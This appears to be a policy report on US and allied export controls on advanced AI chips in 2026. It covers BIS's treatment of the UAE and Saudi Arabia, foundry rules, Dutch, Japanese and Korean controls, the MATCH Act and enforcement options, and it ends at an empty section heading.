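In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Group A:5 and created a list of recipients, including the largest Emirati buyers, that can import advanced chips without a separate licence. According to the Federal Register, the list covers UAE government agencies (including the armed forces), G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It leaves out Emirati state-owned companies and government contractors, which is a big exclusion because the state owns much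 of the economy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, is not on the list, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve it.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* says they must either "become U.S. companies" within 270 days or apply to stay on the list. The rule does not explain what becoming a U.S. company involves. If G42 moved its headquarters and records to the United States, BIS could subpoena them, which would strengthen enforcement. Very little would change in Abu Dhabi if G42 only had to register a holding company in Delaware.

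The July rule also weakened BIS's control over new purchases. BIS had been using licences, which can limit the number of chips and require reports and inspections, but the rule attaches no such conditions to new purchases by approved companies. Conditions on earlier licences still apply to chips shipped under them, and the agreement between the governments may contain other, unpublished conditions. BIS expected the whole rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year and valued the saving in paperwork at $950.

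The rule also helps Emirati investors. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) reports that it reduces some compulsory filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the body that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

### The UAE in the November 2026 rule

Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule imposes a "new license requirement" on advanced chips going to the UAE, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Most other summaries omit this requirement. BIS's summary of the countries it is adding lists only Brazil and the four in Southeast Asia, as does Morrison Foerster's.

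The omission makes sense given how BIS drafted the July rule. BIS wrote a licence requirement for the UAE into the regulation for the weaker class of chips, 3A090.b, but not for the strongest class, 3A090.a, which includes the H100. According to Mondaq, BIS addressed the 3A090.a chips in the preamble, where it said it would keep enforcing an existing requirement. That requirement was the Diffusion Rule's worldwide one, which was still in the regulations although BIS was not enforcing it for most countries.

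In November BIS deleted the worldwide requirement and went back to requiring licences for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, none of which still included the UAE. Without a separate provision, an ordinary trading company in Dubai could have ordered H100s without a licence from 19 November, while a bank in Singapore could not. The provision Holland & Knight describe closes that gap. The legal text seems to be new, but for an Emirati buyer it mostly continues what BIS was already enforcing. It also doesn't mean that BIS groups the UAE with the five countries it named for diversion risk.

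#### What preapproval demands

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but the purchaser and any intermediary need not be. Under the usual definition of end user, which excludes remote customers, an Emirati bank could rent computing power from Core42 without being approved itself. To install the same servers on its own premises, the bank would need a licence or its own place on the list.

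To join the list, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider U.S. national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance capabilities and record. It has not published a minimum standard for any of these, and National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "newly-established, but undefined". The copy of the list in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) shows no additions by late August, about six weeks after the list opened, which is too soon to tell how strict BIS will be.

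Approval does not exempt anyone from the controls on Chinese companies. G42 still needs a licence if it gives them access to more than 12,000,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222.2 GB300s

Renting out 223 chips would cross the threshold. G42's 2025 licence allowed it to buy 35,000, so it could break the rule by renting out less than 1 per cent of them.

The table shows how differently the two countries' buyers stood at the end of November 2026.

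| Buyer | In the UAE | In Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | No licence | Licence |
| Amazon, Microsoft or another listed American company | No licence | Licence |
| National AI company | No licence for G42 until 6 April 2027 | Licence for Humain |
| Other local company | Licence, or a place on the list | Licence |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

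Saudi Arabia is still in Group D:4, so its applicants generally get a presumption of approval, but Amazon needs a licence to equip a data centre in Riyadh. It does not need one in Abu Dhabi, or in Jakarta if its supplier files the monthly reports. BIS justified the UAE's promotion by citing its export control system and its military partnership with the United States, including a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Saudi Arabia is also a close military partner, so the UAE's better treatment probably reflects the Emirati technology agreement and the accompanying investment as much as defence.

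The UAE's new group also means that its chip designers can now qualify for "authorised" status with chip factories. Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered outside Groups A:1 and A:5 and Taiwan cannot obtain this status. The rule therefore excludes Israeli companies, although Israel has a far larger chip-design industry than the UAE.

### What contracts cover and customs officers miss

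In the Gulf, Washington can get a few companies that run very large sites to commit to identifying their tenants, keeping certain people out of the building and undergoing regular inspections. These commitments address remote access directly, which Malaysia's export permit does not. If an American company runs the site, U.S. courts can also reach its American managers and records.

A customs partnership covers people who have made no commitments of their own. G42's contract does not apply to a small trader in a Dubai free zone who orders five servers under a false name and sends them to Hong Kong, but a customs officer might inspect the shipment. The trader needs a licence for advanced chips, and a supplier that checks will ask for it, but the trader can lie. Dubai is one of the world's busiest re-export centres, and American officials have long complained about goods passing through it to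 Iran and, since 2022, to Russia.

Washington therefore needs both in the UAE. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, and the July rule describes the UAE as a "regional leader" in controlling strategic goods. The rule gives no figures on inspections, seizures or prosecutions to support that description. Singapore and Malaysia have court cases and seizures on record, yet BIS made most of their buyers apply for licences four months after it had promoted the UAE.

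Negotiated access has the clear advantage of letting an agency with few inspectors check many chips quickly. G42's 35,000 GB300s would fill about 486 racks, which a small team could check in a few days. Checking the same number of chips scattered among hundreds of buyers in Southeast Asia would take far longer.

### The argument over Gulf access

Supporters of chip exports say that access to American chips gives a wealthy state a reason to side with the United States. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* argues that the UAE's old classification sent a mixed signal because it treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. The best evidence for the supporters' view is G42's break with its Chinese suppliers. G42 made the break while it needed American approval, and removing equipment is expensive to reverse.

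G42's sale of its Chinese investments is less convincing. According to 2024 press reports, the fund holding many of them moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm with ties to Sheikh Tahnoon. If so, the sale reduced G42's formal exposure to China, but much of that exposure stayed with the same circle of owners.

The claim that American sales keep Chinese suppliers out is plausible, but it was weak in 2025. In July of that year, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older AI chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, and that the UAE had shown no interest. Huawei could not have equipped a 5-gigawatt campus. It is also already established in parts of the market that American chip sales do not affect. For example, it opened a cloud centre in Riyadh in 2023. Supporters have a better argument that a government that builds its data centres around Nvidia's software now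 will find it expensive to switch when Chinese chips improve.

In Abu Dhabi, the risk that the wrong people will use AI racks on site is larger than the risk of smuggling, and inspectors can't detect such use by counting racks. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, dismissed the smuggling risk in June 2025, arguing that the racks are about eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so someone can go and count them. He was right that a missing rack would be hard to hide on a big campus. But a GB300 rack that went to a Malaysian customer still turned up in Shanghai, and in the Super Micro case the conspirators allegedly showed inspectors replicas.

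Critics also worry about what happens after the chips are installed. If relations worsened, Washington could cut off new shipments and support, but the chips would stay where they were. American companies would also lobby against a cut-off. Microsoft alone says it will have spent $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. Washington has the most leverage before it approves a shipment, and it regains some each time the buyer wants a newer generation of chips. Approving smaller batches would therefore preserve more leverage. War could also make the chips inaccessible. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE.

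The investment commitments are harder to defend on security grounds. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* describes access for the Emirati government and approved companies as conditional on a promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. An Emirati-funded data centre in Texas does not stop a Chinese company from using one in Abu Dhabi. Washington could freeze the Texas asset in a serious dispute, but officials have mainly presented the investments as an economic benefit. Officials who have won billions of dollars of investment may also be reluctant to report a violation that would put it at risk.

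President Trump's family business adds to this concern. In May 2025 MGX used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family, to invest in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The announcement came two weeks before the Abu Dhabi agreement. The *New York Times* later reported finding no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in return for the other. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed a year earlier to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Even if none of this influenced the chip decisions, it makes them harder to justify to Malaysia or Brazil, whose buyers must satisfy BIS about their governments' export controls.

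BIS could answer some of the criticism by publishing the security conditions, or at least the number of inspections and their results. It will have an opportunity in April 2027, when G42's approval expires. If BIS refused to renew the approval, G42 would have to apply for licences again, and BIS could attach limits and reporting duties to them, but G42 would keep all the chips it had installed by then.

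## Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea

TSMC fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and Taiwanese companies assemble most of the servers that house them. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands to print the chips, and it also relies on Japanese equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron.

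Because there are so few producers, one government can change what the whole world is able to buy. A smuggling ring that loses its route through Kuala Lumpur can try Bangkok, but a Chinese factory that cannot get ASML's most advanced machine has no other supplier. Producer governments can limit how many chips a country gets and which technology it has, but only the country where the chips are installed can find out who is using them. An export officer in Taipei may know that 30 servers are going to a Malaysian company without knowing who will rent them in two years.

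Washington also wants to stop China from making good substitutes for American chips. This affects diversion, because the fewer chips Chinese factories produce, the more their customers will pay smugglers and foreign data centres.

### What allied law allows

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, written in early 2025, compares American export control powers with those of the main allies in the chip supply chain and distinguishes four kinds of control.

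| Kind of control | What it restricts | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based | Particular goods, software and technology | Can single out China and reach foreign-made goods | Can add items of their own, but have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |
| End-user | Sales to named organisations | Entity List | Narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; the EU has to use sanctions |
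| End-use | What the buyer does with the item | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services | What citizens and companies do to help | Includes helping to make advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |

The allies built their systems around international arrangements for controlling weapons technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with military uses, adds items by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even when the process goes well. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state.

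In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because the requirement covered only goods leaving Japan, and Japan had no foreign direct product rule to extend it to chemicals made abroad with Japanese technology.

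Still, CSIS finds that the allies could generally control advanced chips and chipmaking machines under existing laws. The Netherlands and Japan did so for machines in 2023, Japan under a statute from 1949. Weak law therefore explains only part of the gap with the United States, and CSIS attributes the rest to enforcement capacity and political will. American advisers can help an ally draft a regulation or train customs officers, but that won't achieve much if its government thinks the control isn't worthwhile.

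### Taiwan's export list and its server makers

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", which include advanced chips and computers, and it covers some goods in transit. The trade authority also keeps a list of foreign organisations to which Taiwanese companies may not send these goods without permission. In June 2025 the authority added 601 names, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. CSIS had written a few months earlier that no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in this way, so its comparison is out of date on that point.

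Taiwan can also restrict exports to a whole country at short notice. On 23 September 2025 it announced permit requirements for 47 products bound for South Africa, including chips, in a dispute over the status of its office there. It suspended them two days later to allow talks. The dispute had nothing to do with AI or China, but it suggests that Taiwan could require special permits for servers bound for Malaysia or Thailand.

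Taiwan has much less power over goods that have already reached another country. Gigabyte says the rack found in Shanghai left Taiwan with the necessary permits. If the Malaysian customer lied to get the rack, Taiwanese prosecutors might have a case about the paperwork, but the customer and most of the evidence would be abroad. Prosecutors can do more when the suspects are in Taiwan, and have indicted nine people there over smuggled Nvidia chips.

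Taiwanese server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron also build servers in other countries, including Mexico and the United States. A server that Foxconn ships from Mexico to Thailand needs no Taiwanese permit, although BIS can still regulate it under the foreign direct product rule. Wherever they build servers, the companies record which serial numbers they sent to which buyer, and Gigabyte used such records to trace the Shanghai rack. If Taipei required every assembler to keep these records in a common format and release them on request, police in Singapore could check a suspicious server in an afternoon.

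Taiwan has a strong reason to help enforce U.S. controls because it depends on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion. But China and Hong Kong still buy roughly a quarter of its exports, which gives Taipei a reason to limit its own controls to the most advanced technology.

### The foundry rules

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes chips to other companies' designs. It stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American controls, but in 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon from TSMC. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC's engineers knew the chip's physical design in great detail but not who would use it. TSMC alerted Washington and cut Sophgo off. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

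The presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in January 2025, that an advanced logic chip belongs in class 3A090.a, covers anything made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or newer. It binds the specialist companies that package and test finished silicon as well as the foundries. The original rule allowed three ways to rebut it:

- A designer with "approved" or "authorised" status confirms that the chip's performance is below the thresholds.
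- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the original rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS chose a transistor count because a foundry can estimate it without trusting the designer, by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors that its process fits into each square millimetre. The H100's 80 billion transistors occupy 814 square millimetres. At the same density, the 30 billion limit corresponds to:

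30 ÷ 80 × 814 ≈ 305 square millimetres

Phone processors are normally much smaller than that, so most pass. A dishonest buyer could try to get around the limit by ordering several smaller chips. Three chips with 29 billion transistors each would have 87 billion together, more than an H100, though connecting them reduces performance somewhat. The Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the November 2026 changes as an attempt to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from doing this at Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

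#### What changed for chip designers

The November rule barred designers in the five newly listed countries from using the two routes based on transistor counts. According to National Law Review, it also barred designers in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. A Portuguese design firm with a Thai parent loses both routes, even if it has never worked in Thailand.

BIS also added a licence requirement that applies to all destinations. A foundry needs a licence to send finished chips even to Germany if the chips fall under 3A090.a and their designer is neither approved nor authorised.

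Designers get approved status by applying to BIS, which checks them and puts them on a published list. Authorised status is limited to Taiwan and Groups A:1 and A:5 (mostly allies and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement). Under BIS's original rule, authorised status became temporary in April 2026, lasting up to 180 days while BIS considered an application for approved status.

The table shows the options for a designer that is not yet approved and has no foreign parent.

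| Designer's location | Can it be "authorised"? | Can the foundry rely on a transistor count? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Japan, Germany | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | Unclear |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | No | No |
| Vietnam, Saudi Arabia | No | No |

Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. The disruption seems to stem from the wording of the Country Groups. Israel is in D:4, which would rule out the transistor count, according to National Law Review's summary. But BIS describes the change as covering designers in places where AI chips require a licence, and Israel is exempt from that requirement because it is also in A:6. Nvidia's large Israeli design teams should be unaffected, since they work for an approved American company. An independent Israeli start-up would have to apply for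 approval, and a delay of a few months could make it miss a whole product cycle.

The changes affect products well beyond AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back some shipments, for both Chinese and other designers, while it checked them against the new rule. The affected products included chips for phones and self-driving systems. The article presents the 16-nanometre presumption as new, but it dates from January 2025. The recent change leaves fewer designers with an easy way to rebut it.

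The rule's great advantage for BIS is that only a handful of foundries have to comply, mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel. They depend on American equipment, and BIS can impose obligations on them without asking the Taiwanese or South Korean government. Most of the burden falls on small chip designers. 이 counts 24 approved packaging companies worldwide, six of them Korean (including Samsung), and reports that smaller designers had been the main users of the transistor-count routes.

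### Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and has never shipped one to China. Its older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, can also produce fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer several times. Japanese companies make many of the other machines that chip factories use, including those that coat, etch and clean the silicon.

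The Netherlands has required national licences for some immersion lithography machines since September 2023, under a provision of EU law that lets member states add items to their own control lists. It extended the requirement to two older models in September 2024 and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. In October 2025 it tightened its controls on unlisted goods that might be used to make conventional weapons.

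Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023, and Chinese factories stocked up before the controls took effect. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the two countries.

The allied controls also restrict less trade than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese controls would not restrict what their citizens do to help Chinese factories and would include no equivalent of the Entity List. Japan has a list of foreign end users, but it covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Reuters reported that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to licence applications either. A Dutch or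 Japanese licence can include conditions on end use, but once a machine is in a third country, neither government has power over reexports comparable to that of the United States.

Maintenance is probably the most important difference. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that U.S. rules bar the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to. An H100 can run for years without help from Nvidia, but a lithography machine needs spare parts, software and skilled engineers to keep working accurately. A government that controls servicing keeps some leverage after the sale, which Washington mostly lacks with chips.

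None of these powers would help much with remote access. Japan can stop a shipment of etching machines to Shanghai, but its controls on services concern weapons of mass destruction, so it has no obvious export control to stop Tencent from renting chips in Osaka.

### South Korea's memory

Modern AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a fast processor without HBM is a poor AI chip. BIS began to control HBM in December 2024 as part of a rule that also covered more chipmaking machines and expanded U.S. jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The control applies to memory that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. A stack of HBM3, the type used in most H100s, can move up to 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square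 millimetres:

819 ÷ 110 ≈ 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre

American jurisdiction extends to HBM that a Korean company makes in South Korea and sells directly to China. Samsung sold a great deal before the rule took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China had accumulated about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI processor in 2025, uses eight:

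13,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million processors

As with the machines in 2023, a control that buyers can see coming gives them time to build up years of supplies.

Seoul has the legal tools to add controls of its own. It restricts exports of more than 1,400 types of goods to Russia and Belarus, far beyond the international lists. It can also name foreign end users, though CSIS considers this power narrower than the Entity List. Prosecutors have used a law protecting industrial technology against people accused of taking Samsung's memory technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese competitor, including ten indicted in December 2025. These powers don't give Seoul control over a memory stack after a Taiwanese company has packaged it into an H100 and sold it abroad.

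South Korea has shown little sign of wanting a China-wide control on HBM. The American rule already restricts these exports, and Korean officials can tell Beijing that the decision wasn't theirs. Washington could offer an exemption in return for a national control. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, from the part of the December 2024 rule that covers foreign-made machines, and CSIS suggests that South Korea could win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

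Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the companies' standing permission to import this equipment, but it later approved the imports for 2026 under annual licences. Each renewal gives Washington a chance to ask for help, but Beijing could retaliate against the factories if Seoul cooperates too closely.

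### The European Union and its member states

The European Union maintains a common list of controlled goods, and national authorities issue the licences and investigate violations. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used it to control chipmaking machines. Under Article 10, other members can require licences for goods on that state's list. Germany could use these powers too, and it has some leverage because Zeiss and Trumpf make the optics and lasers for ASML's machines in Germany.

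The EU's common list now depends less on Russia's agreement. In November 2025 the EU added items, including some chipmaking and advanced computing equipment, that most Wassenaar members supported but the full group had not adopted. The EU still has no general equivalent of the Entity List. It can restrict exports to a particular Chinese company only through sanctions, which need the agreement of all 27 member governments.

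EU export controls mostly apply at the EU's outer border. The Portuguese operator would not normally need an export licence to sell its H100s to a buyer in Spain, and renting them to a Chinese subsidiary in Portugal would not be an export of the chips.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon give the allies a deadline to match U.S. restrictions on chipmaking machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would require the U.S. government to negotiate for these restrictions and to impose them itself on foreign companies if the negotiations fail. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would have banned the sale of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law.

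Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill with few changes. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The package also includes the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The latter would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and has its own provisions on remote access. If those provisions survive, they could settle some doubts about whether BIS may regulate rentals.

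*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Senate version of the MATCH Act that allows 150 days for negotiations, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If the president signed that version on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, or as late as 17 August with the extension. The House version allows 240 days from the start, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* (amuse on X). The Senate version would have set a policy of refusing licences to service machines at designated Chinese factories. Eastland reports that negotiators have since softened this, so companies would need American permission for the work but would not face an outright ban.

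The Dutch government objects to the bill on principle as well as over money. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch wanted to make sure the bill did not pass. The newsletter amuse on X, which opposes the bill, reports that the European Union has also objected.

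ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The loss could be smaller, because some of ASML's Chinese customers buy older machines that the bill may not cover. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that restrictions would make Chinese companies develop competing machines faster. They probably would, but China has subsidised its own toolmakers for more than a decade, even when it could buy almost anything from ASML except EUV machines.

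The fear of Chinese retaliation is better founded. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Beijing responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short of simple components, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had already condemned the American measures as such a threat.

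Supporters of the bill answer that each ally is waiting for the others. CNAS (2026) describes a coordination problem in which restrictions work only if everyone adopts them, and no country wants to be the first to give up Chinese sales. A common deadline could help, because the Dutch government would know that the Japanese government faced the same one. The threat behind the deadline is also credible, since ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

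Opponents prefer to leave the bargaining to the president. The amuse on X article points out that Washington has won Dutch cooperation without a statute. During Trump's first term, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment about an EUV machine bound for China, and the export licence lapsed. Later, the Netherlands extended its controls to two older ASML models and took over their licensing from the United States. These are good examples, but private diplomacy has left the most important gap, servicing, open for years despite repeated American requests.

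The act would do little about smuggled or rented H100s, and it might make them harder to find. BIS needs European governments to tell it which Chinese companies use data centres in their countries, and it cannot compel them to. Dutch officials may be slower to answer BIS while their government is fighting an American bill aimed at the country's most valuable company. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

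## Securing cooperation and allocating enforcement staff

Under the MATCH Act, Washington would threaten allied governments with a deadline, but the Dutch reaction suggests that it can't rely on threats alone. Washington can offer the government of a country that matters something, threaten it, help it enforce its own laws, or act without it. In most places, Washington also needs someone to visit data centres and inspect the servers, and in 2025 BIS had about a dozen officers abroad to do that.

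### Offering access

A licence is the simplest thing to offer, and Washington can get the most in return before signing it, as in the Gulf. An exemption is worth more to a government because it covers all the country's companies. When BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands from part of its December 2024 rule on chipmaking machines, both had already adopted national controls. By exempting them, BIS gave up control over many individual sales. If Tokyo licenses the export of a machine that BIS would have refused, BIS can do little except object.

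BIS can also approve a buyer in advance, checking a company once and then letting it import without separate licences. Because BIS can withdraw the approval, the company has a reason to keep complying. But BIS has abolished its approval programme for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates now appears to be the only country with a list of preapproved chip buyers. A Malaysian operator willing to accept inspections in return for faster deliveries has no programme to apply to, although BIS could put such terms in a licence. Singapore's talks with BIS about "trusted access" might produce a similar arrangement.

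The American AI exports programme, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025, is a newer offer. It is meant to help groups of American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications, and federal agencies can help finance the sales. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the department's International Trade Administration invited proposals on 16 March 2026. The Chinese paper describes a "dual-track" policy in which Washington tightens its review of chip exports while selling packages that include American security standards.

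A package's advantage for enforcement is that the parties settle the terms before any hardware arrives, so the contract can require customer screening, usage records and inspections. U.S. officials would have to insist on those terms, though, and the programme is run by officials whose job is to promote exports. No government appears to have made an enforcement commitment under the programme so far.

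### Threatening consequences

The November 2026 rule sets out several possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion and for foreign companies and individuals involved in it, and these penalties affect different people.

| Threatened penalty | Who pays first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Import restrictions | The country's exporters, few of whom deal in chips | American buyers pay too, and BIS needs authority outside export control law |
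| New licence requirements for chips | Local chip buyers | Already in force in the five named countries |
| A worse Country Group | Importers of many controlled goods | Hits aircraft parts and laboratory equipment along with servers |
| Entity List or a temporary export ban | The company or person named | The owners can register a new company |

The rule's opening summary of these penalties does not define tolerating evasion or explain how a country could rebut the accusation. A government that makes arrests may therefore worry that they will count against it. BIS does have a possible route to import restrictions through Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, under which it investigates whether imports threaten national security and the president can restrict those that do. But a Section 232 case concerns a product, so it would be an awkward way to punish a country for what happened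 in its data centres.

A narrower threat has worked before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* reports that in October 2022 BIS announced it could tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented end-use checks. Under the accompanying policy, BIS could put a company on the Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder, if its government did not allow a check within 60 days. After another 60 days without a check, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS had added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List in 2023 because timely checks had not been scheduled. In August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese companies from the list after completing checks on them.

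That policy had a deadline and a clear way out, and it gave Chinese companies a reason to lobby their government for the visit. The November rule's general warning has none of these features. BIS could add them by, for example, giving a government 60 days to arrange visits to ten named sites.

U.S. pressure also worked in Turkey. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2024 that Turkey had changed its customs system to block about four dozen categories of American-origin goods from going to Russia, after warnings from U.S. officials. A customs rule was enough because the problem was goods crossing the border, but it would not stop remote rental of computing power, which requires no shipment.

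Tariff pressure has produced written promises to cooperate, including Malaysia's trade agreement and the Thai and Indonesian joint statements. Washington still listed all three countries in November 2026. If they see no benefit from their promises, the next one will be harder to get.

### Helping governments enforce their own laws

Training foreign officials is cheap but slow to produce results. The State Department runs a long-standing programme that trains foreign customs officers and helps governments write export control laws. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before a nuclear security summit in Washington. American officials had been pressing Malaysia for more than six years, since the discovery in 2003 that a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme. The Act is the legal basis for Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement for AI chips.

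Shared intelligence can work much faster, as it did when American officials showed the Dutch an assessment about an EUV machine. But intelligence agencies are reluctant to reveal to a foreign court how they got their information, so police may learn from a tip which warehouse to visit while prosecutors still have no evidence they can use at trial.

For a case like Aperia's, Singaporean prosecutors need the certificate the buyer signed, proof that it was false, and probably a witness from the server maker to testify that the company relied on it. Much of this evidence is in California or Texas. The manufacturer's shipping record, with an employee to explain it, could decide the case, but a serial number in a secret report is of little use. Singapore's law also limits the help it can give other countries. In February 2025 the minister Tan See Leng said Singapore's customs would help foreign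 investigators "to the extent our law permits", according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*.

BIS may soon have more expertise to lend. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the bureau wants 38 more specialised engineers, partly to serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. One of them could testify for a Malaysian prosecutor who had to prove that goods described as "electronic components" were AI servers, if the local court accepted foreign experts.

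Helping foreign police takes agents' time away from American cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) reports an average workload of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. An agent with that workload will usually give a foreign police force's letter the lowest priority. Singapore's complaints about the Megaspeed investigation show how much this can annoy a partner.

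### Acting without the host government

BIS doesn't need a foreign government's help to fine a company with a lot to lose in the United States. Peters (2026) gave Congress recent examples in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. BIS fined the American software company Cadence $95 million and settled with Applied Materials for $252 million, both over sales to companies on the Entity List. It also fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to listed companies. Exyte is a German engineering group, so the penalty shows that BIS can punish at least some foreign transfers if the company responsible would rather pay than lose access to American goods.

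Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, wants Congress to raise the maximum fine, which is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For AI servers, the first limit usually matters more. Suppose that BIS catches a quarter of smuggled servers, as in Epoch AI's median estimate, and always collects the maximum:

25% × 200% = 50% of the servers' value

Leaving aside prison and confiscated goods, a smuggler who could sell servers in China for more than 50 per cent above cost would still expect a profit after fines. In practice the expected fine is much lower, because BIS rarely collects anything from a shell company in Bangkok. Larger fines would deter manufacturers and cloud companies more than they would deter smugglers.

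### How an end-use check proceeds

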